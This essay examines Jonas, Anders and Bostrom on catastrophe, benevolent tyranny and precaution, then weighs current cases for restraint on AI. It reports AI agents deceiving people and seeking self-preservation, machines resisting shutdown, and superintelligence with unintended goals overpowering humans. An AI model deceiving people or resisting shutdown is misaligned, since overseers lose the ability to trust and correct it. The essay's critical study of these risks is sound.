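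People who say the alarm about ozone was unfounded are therefore wrong, and Jonas's defence fits Molina and Rowland well. Their case is unusually easy to judge, though, because part of the predicted damage did occur. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there might have been no hole to measure, and the sceptics would have a better case today.

The episode only partly supports Dupuy. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so people can act on a forecast without seeing the damage or thinking it fated. But the international cuts came after the hole appeared, and after DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had begun to expect a market for substitutes. That fits a finding, which Dupuy borrows from an English researcher, that communities recognise a danger to the extent that they think they can solve it.

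### Warnings nobody could refute

Critics may say that Jonas has given alarmists a permanent excuse, since any failed prophet can claim that his warning worked. Anders knew a religious version of the problem, in which some early Christians came close to presenting the delay of God's kingdom as proof that it was on its way. He also mentions a church leader in Pontus, on the Black Sea, whose prophecy proved false, but who had at least made it testable by telling people to stop believing in scripture if it failed.

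Jonas's defence is an excuse only if alarmists may use it without evidence. A warning that something will happen unless people change course is proved wrong if they do not change course and it still does not happen. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Schelling recalled, in a lecture that Dupuy quotes, that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Over the next decade the number of warheads in the world rose from about 20,000 to about 38,000, and there was no nuclear war. Snow could not claim that his warning had worked, because the nuclear powers did the opposite of what he asked.

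In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes anyone began. Famines that decade killed a few million. His admirers cannot claim that his warning saved the rest, because he had said that nothing could. This is a problem for Dupuy, whose doomsayer has to announce the catastrophe as fate and so resembles Ehrlich more than Molina and Rowland.

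Snow was wrong to claim certainty, but the danger may still have been great. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said "We lucked out" in an interview quoted in Inference. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged such luck, while scholars have failed to account for it. If luck prevented a nuclear war, the people who warned of one were right about the danger but had little to do with averting it.

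Anders set no date and did not call the catastrophe certain, so decades of peace do not refute him as they refute Snow. They do not show that he helped keep the peace either. To show that, someone would have to examine what governments did in particular crises and whether the kind of fear he tried to spread influenced their decisions.

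## Who may enforce survival

Jonas doubted that people who vote every few years would make sacrifices for people who do not exist yet. In the later chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he asked what kind of government could make a whole population live more modestly, and he was willing to consider tyranny. Anders distrusted governments too much to consider that, but in his eighties he said that private citizens could be justified in killing those who endangered humanity.

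### Sacrifice and elections

Jonas made this discussion conditional on an "apocalyptic situation", in which carrying on as before would lead to universal catastrophe. Rich countries would then have to consume much less, for the sake of poorer countries and later generations. He thought the liberal state was poorly suited to demand this, because it mainly protects people's safety, otherwise leaves them alone, and puts their rights before their duties.

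Communist states seemed to have some advantages because they could impose unpopular measures without facing an election, and Marxism taught a "spirit of frugality" and could make people enthusiastic about sacrifice. Loehr (2024) explains in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann* that Jonas at first sight thought socialism better suited to the future because it was closer to renunciation. Jonas then examined real communist states and found that Marxists shared the capitalists' faith in technical progress. This left him with a sober Marxism that promised no paradise, which Dinneen describes as his preferred framework if a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" ever became necessary.

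The political scientist Kerry Whiteside objected that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen replies that Jonas discussed actual regimes and their difficulties. But the tyranny Jonas had in mind is still idealised, and a well-intentioned, well-informed democracy with the right insights would do just as well.

In the interview *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad* (Greisch, Gillen and Jonas, 1991), Jonas gave population growth as his simplest example. He said that couples would have to stop at two children and that a democracy had only weak means of getting them to. The worldwide average fell from 3.3 children per woman around 1990 to about 2.25 by 2024, when it was below two in most rich democracies, none of which had set a limit. Parents had smaller families mainly for their own reasons, so Jonas could still be right that few people make sacrifices for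 the unborn. In 2018, for example, the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after a few weeks of protests. But he was wrong to assume that a problem as large as population growth could be solved only by sacrifice or force.

### The good lie

Even a tyrant needs some cooperation, so Jonas considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public. He called this a "dangerous game" and referred to the noble lie in Plato's *Republic*, a myth meant to make citizens accept their places. Jonas imagined leaders who would act on the fear of catastrophe "under the mask of the principle of hope". People would think they were building a better world when they were really cutting back to avoid a disaster. Society should be as equal as possible, and look equal where it could not be. Political science might need a "new Machiavelli", who would have to teach in secret.

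Jonas published all this in a book, so he did not keep it secret. He also wondered whether he was underestimating people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, and he called this the better hope.

The Italian philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whose objection Dinneen reports, argues that the noble lie is self-contradictory because it imposes a responsibility that people ought to take on freely. People who save fuel because they believe a false promise do what responsibility requires without taking responsibility for anything. If genuine human life means a life capable of responsibility, a state that deceived its people for generations would destroy what it was trying to protect. The objection has less force against a single lie in a crisis.

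There is also the practical objection that a government allowed to lie to save humanity can also lie about its own actions that endanger humanity, and its citizens have no way to tell the two kinds of lie apart. In April 1979, the year Jonas's book came out, anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992.

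### Against Bloch's hope

Jonas chose his German title, "The Principle of Responsibility", as a reply to "The Principle of Hope", a huge work by the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1885–1977). Bloch thought that human beings were unfinished, and that their daydreams, fairy tales and religions anticipated a classless society in which they would be at home. He expected a great deal from technology, writing that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium would be enough to make the Sahara disappear and turn Greenland and Antarctica into a Riviera.

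Jonas's first objection was that the Earth has limited food and raw materials, and that even unlimited clean energy would end up as heat. Melting the Antarctic ice would also raise the sea by nearly sixty metres. His second objection was that earlier people were not rough drafts of something better. In the 1991 interview he said that Nietzsche's superman had already appeared from time to time, and asked whether there could be a better Michelangelo, Beethoven or Francis of Assisi.

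Jonas's third, moral objection was that an absolute end seems to justify any means. He supposed that even Stalin had some great end in view. He was wary of gentler ideals too. When Greisch and Gillen asked him about an idyllic society that chose to limit itself, he replied that such a society could support only so many people, and that someone might decide to eliminate the rest.

This objection also applies to Jonas. A ruler who believes he is preventing extinction pursues as absolute a goal as one who is building paradise, and he can justify his actions more easily. Jonas hoped that a "utopia of moderation" would be safer, but a ruler with moderate aims can still use terrible means to achieve them.

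### Threat or recommendation?

Richard Wolin, an American historian of ideas, complained in 2001 that scholars had neglected these chapters, and drew attention to the benign tyranny in them. Vittorio Hösle, a German philosopher, admired the same chapters as a "grandiose blend of Platonism and Machiavellianism". Chernilo thinks Jonas favoured a benevolent technocracy, and finds this hard to reconcile with Jonas's own account of how Jews lost their civil freedoms in Nazi Germany.

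Dinneen reads the passages as an application of the heuristic of fear. He thinks Jonas describes tyranny to frighten people into cutting back while they still have a choice. This reading fits Jonas's remark that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

Jonas's later interviews count against part of this reading. In *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (1994), published the year after he died, he insisted that he had only weighed the advantages of communism, not proclaimed them. But he also said he had thought communist states might do better in some respects, because they could hold down their people's consumption. He was greatly surprised to learn that they had polluted more than the capitalist West, and he still did not understand why. If he had meant tyranny only as a threat, their pollution would hardly have surprised him. The interview suggests that he took tyranny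 seriously as a last resort, though he did not want it.

The failure is easier to explain than Jonas thought. The state owned the factories it was supposed to inspect and rewarded managers for output. People who lived downwind often could not find out what they were breathing. The state's freedom from elections, which Jonas had counted as an advantage, also contributed, because these people could not vote anyone out of office over the pollution.

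Jonas did not conclude that democracy would succeed. He said voters care more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet. He thought a free worldwide agreement would be best, but he could not see how rich and poor countries would reach one, and he saw no alternative. He thought an honest philosopher should admit to being perplexed.

His one practical proposal was to write humanity's basic long-term interests into constitutions, beside human rights, where short-term majorities could not easily change them. Germany added a clause in 1994 that protects the natural foundations of life for future generations. In 2021 its constitutional court relied on that clause when it ruled that a climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and ordered parliament to set clearer targets. This is much better than tyranny, because the court could correct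 the government and voters could still replace it.

The philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987), in his *Laudatio* for Jonas when Jonas received a German peace prize, said that the conditions of human survival are not subject to a vote. He was right that a majority cannot make a poisoned river safe. But he added that nobody has privileged knowledge of these conditions, so people have to discuss them. This is a good reason not to let a tyrant decide what they are, even one who claims to be well informed.

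### Refusing to work, and killing

Anders also thought that humanity's survival was at stake, but he rejected a new authoritarian order imposed from above. Grelz explains that Anders expected such an order to widen the Promethean gap by taking decisions even further out of people's hands. He looked instead to workers and scientists. In the 1960s he discussed a "product strike", in which they would refuse to make certain things because they objected to the products themselves, rather than to win better pay as in an ordinary strike.

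In April 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. West Germany never built any, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Refusal can stop a project if it needs rare skills and nearly everyone who has them refuses. It is much less effective where others can take over the work or where, as Anders pointed out, people do not know what their work is for.

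After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, Anders went much further in an interview with the German magazine *natur*. Dries (2019) sets out Anders's reasoning in *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung*. Anders argued that people on a boat can throw their waste into the sea, but there is nowhere outside the world to put radioactive waste. He also said that American nuclear missiles occupied West Germany. Humanity was therefore, in his view, in a "global emergency" in which non-violence could no longer achieve anything. He dismissed protest happenings as make-believe and the smashing of machines as pointless. He held that people were allowed, and perhaps obliged, to kill those who were prepared to kill humanity. He said that violence could never be an end in itself and that its purpose was a world without violence.

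The interview caused an uproar. One of the fiercest replies came from Horst Mahler, a lawyer who had helped found the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and who later became a neo-Nazi. In an open letter he called Anders a "desk murderer" and compared him to Hitler and Himmler, though he also wrote that in 1970 he would have thought Anders a prophet.

Most people accept that one may kill an attacker when nothing else will stop him, so abuse of this kind does not answer Anders. But that justification requires an imminent attack, a person carrying it out, and some prospect that killing him will prevent it. Killing a man who lobbies for nuclear power meets none of these conditions. Anders also treated power stations and missiles as one threat, but a reactor accident, even one as terrible as Chernobyl, cannot wipe out humanity.

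Anders also had trouble saying who the killers were. If most people who contribute to mass death are "guiltlessly guilty", as he had told Eatherly, few of them are simply prepared to kill humanity, and whoever replaces someone who is killed will do the same work. In July 1986 the Red Army Faction murdered Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist who directed research at Siemens, and his driver, Eckhard Groppler. The murders did not close any reactors. Germany gave up nuclear power through ordinary legislation that its parliament passed in 2002 and 2011.

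### Watching everyone

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the closest modern counterpart to Jonas's tyranny. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly useful inventions and some that both help and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that it would be harder than that.

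Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no body can reliably stop states from harming everyone, and people's motives vary so widely that some would be willing to cause destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so his argument does not depend on extinction.

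Preventive policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond at once. He estimates that it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If the system flagged one innocent person in a million each day, the police would have 8,000 false alarms to deal with.

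Jonas and Bostrom were worried about different kinds of culprit. In Jonas's slow catastrophe nearly everyone does a little harm, so a government has to change how most people live, but it can tolerate some cheating. With an easily made weapon, nearly everyone is harmless, but a government has to watch them all and can tolerate no cheating. (Bostrom's paper also covers cases like Jonas's, in which many people have reasons to do slight damage.)

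Bostrom thinks the ability to set up such a system quickly might one day save civilisation, but he does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the system now. He says despots could abuse it, and that it might make a lasting worldwide tyranny more likely. Another option is to stop the dangerous invention, as some people now propose for superintelligent AI, but a worldwide ban also needs someone to enforce it.

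### An emergency without an end

The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, the German president signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The government presented it as a defence against communist violence, and it stayed in force until 1945. Dries mentions that Anders fled to Paris right after the fire because his name was in the playwright Bertolt Brecht's telephone book.

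People usually justify emergency powers by saying that they are temporary. A Roman dictator, for example, could serve for at most six months. But on Anders's account humanity can never lose the ability to destroy itself, so his global emergency, and any powers claimed because of it, can never end.

Giving survival absolute priority makes this worse, because any measure that lowers the risk at all then outranks every right that stands in its way. A government that said it could lower the risk by one in a million by cancelling elections would only have to show that its figure was correct. Kolednjak, in *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, reads Jonas as holding that tolerance has no justification where it endangers the long-term conditions of human life. That is reasonable when someone is breeding a plague, but alarming if the government decides what counts as a danger and no danger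 is too small.

Coronel Tarancón describes the "eco-authoritarian dilemma", in which people will not tolerate the measures that ecology requires. He hopes a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe will make people accept the measures as a lesser evil, whereas paranoid fear helps authoritarians. For this to work, people outside the government must be free to check the science.

The strongest argument against emergency rule uses Jonas's own standard. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10 per cent, and a worldwide surveillance state would lower it to 4 per cent. Suppose also that this state would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny under which nobody could live a responsible life. The chance of avoiding both disasters would then be 96 per cent times 90 per cent, or about 86 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the surveillance state. The surveillance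 state would improve the odds only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below about 6 per cent.

Nobody knows how likely an all-powerful ruler is to stay well-intentioned, so Jonas's rule of giving the bad forecast priority over the good one applies. The bad forecast is that the ruler's intentions will turn bad, and a long history of tyrants supports it. By his own rule, Jonas should have rejected benevolent tyranny, at least on a world scale.

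He could have replied that existence comes before essence, but a government that watched everyone constantly would be very hard to overthrow. Unchecked rulers can also endanger existence. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, partly because officials who were afraid to report bad harvests reported record ones. A ruler who hears only good news about a dangerous technology could make a similar mistake that endangers the whole world.

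None of this rules out enforcement. International inspectors already monitor uranium and plutonium in many countries. They can do this without watching every citizen because such material is scarce and hard to produce. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, inspectors would have to enter every home, and people would need courts and elections even more to keep the inspectors in check.

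## The precautionary principle and arguments for restraint on AI

Jonas sometimes gets credit for the precautionary principle, a rule many governments have for acting on dangers that nobody has yet proved. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson wrote in her preface to a 2008 collection of essays on his work that he had formulated the principle, and Bertrand Guillaume set out to test that claim.

### An older German rule

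The dates suggest that Jonas did not originate the precautionary principle. The West German government wrote *Vorsorge*, a word for both care and provision, into its first environmental programme in 1971. A 1974 law on air pollution required factory owners to take precautions against harmful emissions as far as the technology of the day allowed, and by 1976 officials were using the term *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Jonas gave his Los Angeles talk in 1972 and published his book in 1979. The University of Copenhagen's glossary entry *Precautionary principle* traces the modern idea to the German legal term. Bobbert (2025) finds the practice earlier, in nineteenth-century public health. In the best-known case, the London doctor John Snow persuaded parish officials in 1854 to take the handle off a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera, thirty years before most doctors accepted that a germ in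 the water caused the disease.

Jonas never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip* either. Guillaume notes that Jonas wrote of *Vorsicht*, which became "caution" in the English edition and *précaution* or *prudence* in the French one. French readers therefore found the legal term *précaution* in Jonas's text, which may help explain why so many writers who connect him with the principle are French.

The principle has several forms, some much stricter than others. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular measure. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and said that those who propose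 an activity should bear the burden of proof. American drug companies already bear this kind of burden, since they have had to show since 1938 that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. The European Commission took a middle course in 2000, saying that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and be open to revision as scientists learn more.

Guillaume thinks Jonas's principle differs from all such legal rules in two ways. Legal precaution is provisional, because officials expect to adjust the measures as research reduces the uncertainty, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. Legal precaution also weighs costs, while Jonas described an absolute duty to the future. Guillaume considers the legal rule too weak for the dangers it is supposed to address, because economic considerations keep diluting it, but he admits that nobody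 has worked out how a democracy could put Jonas's principle into practice.

He overstates the contrast when he adds that the possibility of disaster is enough for Jonas. Jonas asked for sufficiently well-founded possibilities before acting. But the differences over cost and duration are real, and people who now call for restraint on artificial intelligence disagree over them too. Some want to stop until the evidence improves, while others want to stop permanently.

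### Four cases for holding back

The shortest argument for restraint is a thirty-word statement from October 2025, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically all mental work. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a ban, not for a temporary pause like the one requested in a 2023 open letter. But the ban would end once both conditions were met, which makes it a pause with no set end date. In that respect it resembles legal precaution more than Jonas's permanent duty.

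Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) make a longer and much gloomier case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Similarly, natural selection gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide none. A superintelligent AI would therefore probably end up with goals that nobody intended. Whatever those goals were, it could pursue them better with more energy and raw materials, and with no humans to switch it off or build a rival. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the AI would win a conflict with humans and nobody would survive the first failure, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an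 international treaty to stop the work.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, explicitly appeals to precaution. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry about agents, systems that plan and act on their own. In experiments, such systems have deceived people and tried to preserve themselves although nobody told them to. The researchers fear that people could lose control of AI and be unable to regain it. "Following the precautionary principle", they call for a safer kind of AI that would still be useful. Slides prepared for a committee of the California State Assembly similarly argue that the precautionary principle applies because the severity is extreme and the likelihood unknown.

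Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" rather than giving up advanced AI. It would explain the world and answer questions, with an honest estimate of its own uncertainty, but would not pursue goals. It could also check other AI systems' planned actions and block dangerous ones. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview recorded in April 2026, he called it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. His critics doubt that the design would be as safe in practice as on paper, and think that it may come too late.

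The fourth case is a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the aim as keeping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. Congress has not passed the bill.

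According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say that current models can automate such research, so the bill would apparently outlaw systems that the leading companies already use.

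Jonas would have understood the reason for this, since he thought people should be most careful at the beginning, before a technology gains momentum. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late to help. But the words "could lead to" set no threshold of probability. An ordinary programming tool could lead to superintelligence if researchers used it in their work towards that goal. Jonas left the same gap by not explaining what makes a danger sufficiently well founded, and the gap matters more in a law that carries prison sentences.

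Some people who worry about AI also object to the bill's permanence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting years, and that the United States certainly needs an AI agency. But he opposes a permanent ban that the country would adopt alone.

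### The deaths that delay would cost

Jonas wrote as though people who gave up a risky technology would mostly lose luxuries. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the best case that people who gave up AI would lose their lives. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. A superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might cure these diseases, reverse ageing, and protect humanity from wars and engineered plagues. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have.

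He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

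Hardly anyone would take a 97 per cent chance of death for the sake of an average, and Bostrom does not suggest that they should. He observes that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years or die at once, and he allows for such caution in later versions of the model. He also replaces the choice between now and never with a question about timing. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, the wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is:

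*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting does not pay. With Bostrom's death rates, it gives these results:

| Risk of launching today | Best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if the risk halves every year |
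|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In one case of the model, the risk of extinction starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so a year's delay lowers it from 10 to 9 per cent. But in the model, 2.5 per cent of people are assumed to die during that year and miss the benefits, so more people can be expected to die because of the delay than to be saved by it.

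That assumption overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by dividing one by 40 years, which would be right if people died at the same rate at every age. Most people die old, so the actual rate is much lower. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that death rate, the formula gives an optimal wait of between four and five years instead of an immediate launch. Yearly deaths among people now alive will rise as they age, so a delay of several decades would still mean a great many deaths.

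Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety from the real system. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system clever enough to be worth studying may be clever enough to escape the laboratory.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. The authorities enforcing the pause might become totalitarian, or it might become permanent without anyone having chosen that. These are serious objections to badly designed bans, and some apply to the American bill, but they are weaker against an agreement with inspections and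 a review date.

The calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom's 2003 calculation also counted future people, and under it even a small reduction in risk justified an enormous delay. The two papers are consistent, since they begin from different moral assumptions, but they show how much the result depends on whether the unborn count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as an argument for speed and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, and regards it as one part of a more complicated view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent. He is 58 and would be among those who gain from an early success, but he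 thinks the race towards superintelligence endangers his chance of reaching 65.

Jonas had already rejected the comparison with surgery, because a patient consents to his own operation and other people survive if it fails. Bostrom writes that if nobody builds superintelligence, "everyone dies". This is true of everyone now alive, but they would die at different times, and humanity would continue through people born later.

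Bostrom can reply in Jonas's own terms, because Jonas made an exception for a statesman trying to save his nation from a supreme evil. If death from old age is such an evil, superintelligence would be a rescue rather than a luxury. Jonas did not think death from old age was such an evil, and in a 1992 essay, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", he again defended death as partly good, for the sake of newcomers. Even readers who think this is too favourable a view of death can accept his narrower point that a terrible loss to individuals does not entitle them to risk the existence of everyone who might come after them.

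### Jonas's claims and theirs

The table below compares Jonas's claims with the main argument of each of the four cases for restraint. "Same" means the argument is essentially his, and "other grounds" means it leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons.

| Jonas's claim | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bengio and colleagues | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want to build must remove the doubt | Same | Other grounds | Same | Same, for the pause |
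| People may be unable to undo a mistake | Absent | Other grounds | Other grounds | Other grounds |
| Nobody may stake other people without their consent | Other grounds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Nobody can rely on long-range forecasts | Other grounds | Absent | Same | Absent |
| Nobody may trade survival for a splendid future | Other grounds | Other grounds | Other grounds | Same |

Arguments for restraint on AI come closest to Jonas on the burden of proof. Bengio argues, as Jonas did, that nobody knows how likely the disaster is, and that it would be so bad that the doubt should count against building. The October statement and the American pause also put the burden on builders to show that their work is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares take on the burden themselves and try to show that disaster is almost certain. If they are right, nobody needs a special rule for cases of doubt, because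 weighing outcomes by their probability would also lead a person to refuse to build. A reader who is only partly convinced, and puts the risk at 10 per cent, needs some further reason to support a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Jonas about forecasting. Jonas thought long-range forecasts so unreliable that people needed a rule for choosing between them. Yudkowsky and Soares separate hard predictions from easy ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, for example, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be after an hour. They claim to know that superintelligence would kill people, but not when it will arrive or how it would kill them. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have often seen ice melt and have never seen a superintelligence. The signatories of the October statement expect that scientists will one day be able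 to reach a consensus. Jonas would have doubted that any consensus about something so new could be reliable.

The arguments about irreversibility reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Jonas thought people could not easily abandon a technology once they had come to depend on it. Bengio and the book both warn of a machine that resists being switched off, and the American bill would require its proposed agency to remove any capacity to subvert shutdown commands. Dependence made leaded petrol hard to give up, and AI could combine dependence with active resistance. A hospital that had replaced most of its doctors with software could not switch it off when it began to misbehave, even if the software did not resist.

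Consent plays a surprisingly small part in the AI texts. The October statement comes closest to requiring it, because its signatories want strong public support before anyone proceeds. But only living people can give that support. Jonas thought nobody could assume that future humanity would agree to a gamble with its existence, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough for him.

Jonas's refusal to gamble for a splendid future appears most clearly among the bill's supporters. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", a sentence Jonas could have written. The other advocates of restraint do not object to pursuing such a future. They think people can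 have most of its benefits without the gamble, or that the gamble is certain to fail at present.

### Numbers, mechanisms and remedies

Jonas never said how likely a catastrophe was, but people who argue about AI constantly do, with figures ranging from well under 1 per cent to nearly 100. Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Such numbers are guesses, but they let critics test an argument in ways they cannot test Jonas's. Critics can ask whether the person who offers the number also accepts other risks of that size, and what evidence would bring the estimate below the acceptable limit.

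The AI writers also specify how things would go wrong. Jonas thought mainly of side effects that add up, such as pollution from millions of engines, and of techniques that people might use on one another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from goals that training produces in the machine. Researchers can look for a mechanism this precise by testing whether a model deceives its users or tries to avoid being replaced, and they can try to change the training. Nobody could run a comparable test on Jonas's general claim that technology outruns foresight.

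Understandably, many of these writers hope for a technical solution. Jonas put more trust in self-restraint. He wanted people to gain a "power over power", in a phrase Guillaume quotes, meaning the ability to limit their own technology by choice. Bengio wants a better machine, and even Yudkowsky and Soares do not reject superintelligence for ever. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building it after a very long delay, with the help of people genetically engineered to be clever enough to do it safely. Jonas would have objected strongly, since he had asked who was fit to redesign human beings, and this plan would redesign some of them to manage another dangerous invention.

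Finally, Jonas wanted to preserve something people already have, whereas the Future of Life Institute looks forward to a renaissance in which AI tools help people flourish and solve their most pressing problems. A catastrophe would destroy that future as well. The promise of such a future makes restraint easier to recommend to people who are poor or ill, but also easier to abandon, because anyone who values that future enough can come to think that a small risk is worth taking.

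### The torpedo that seeks its target

Jonas wrote about intelligent machines long before they were widely feared. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and two colleagues had argued that some machines, such as a torpedo that steers towards its target, have purposes of their own. Jonas replied, in an essay he later included in *The Phenomenon of Life*, that serving a purpose is different from having one. In his view, the torpedo serves the purpose of the sailors who fire it. It corrects its course when it drifts, but hitting the ship does not matter to it, because nothing does. An animal that hunts also corrects its course, but success matters to the animal because it will starve if it fails.

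In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke draw on Jonas to argue that a robot's goals belong to its designers as long as the robot does not have to keep itself in existence. A living thing must act to continue existing, whereas a robot still exists when it does nothing. They conclude that engineers who want machines with a real point of view should study how a system could produce and maintain itself.

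That advice is alarming if Bengio is right about self-preservation. His slides for the California State Assembly describe it as something that all living beings share and that AI may acquire in several ways. Models learn to imitate people, who want to live. A system trained to achieve a goal may learn that being switched off would prevent it from doing so. Competition between developers may favour systems that preserve themselves.

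Jonas could say that such a system only behaves as if it wanted to survive. He might be right, but a torpedo can sink a ship without caring about the outcome. The argument for restraint requires machines to reliably steer towards a result and overcome obstacles, not to have any inner concern. Jonas's theory of the organism is therefore no reason to be less afraid of AI.

His distinction affects who is responsible. If a machine has no purposes, it cannot answer for what it does, so the people who build and use it must. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its model decided. If people let such machines make all the important decisions, there may be nobody left who can be responsible for those decisions.

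### Handing over the decisions

AI leaders argued publicly about human control of AI in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expected people to let superintelligent AI take over decision-making, and thought this would be right in many cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke up for human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Newsweek, he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs a society from one that performs a task such as driving. Axios stood by its report.

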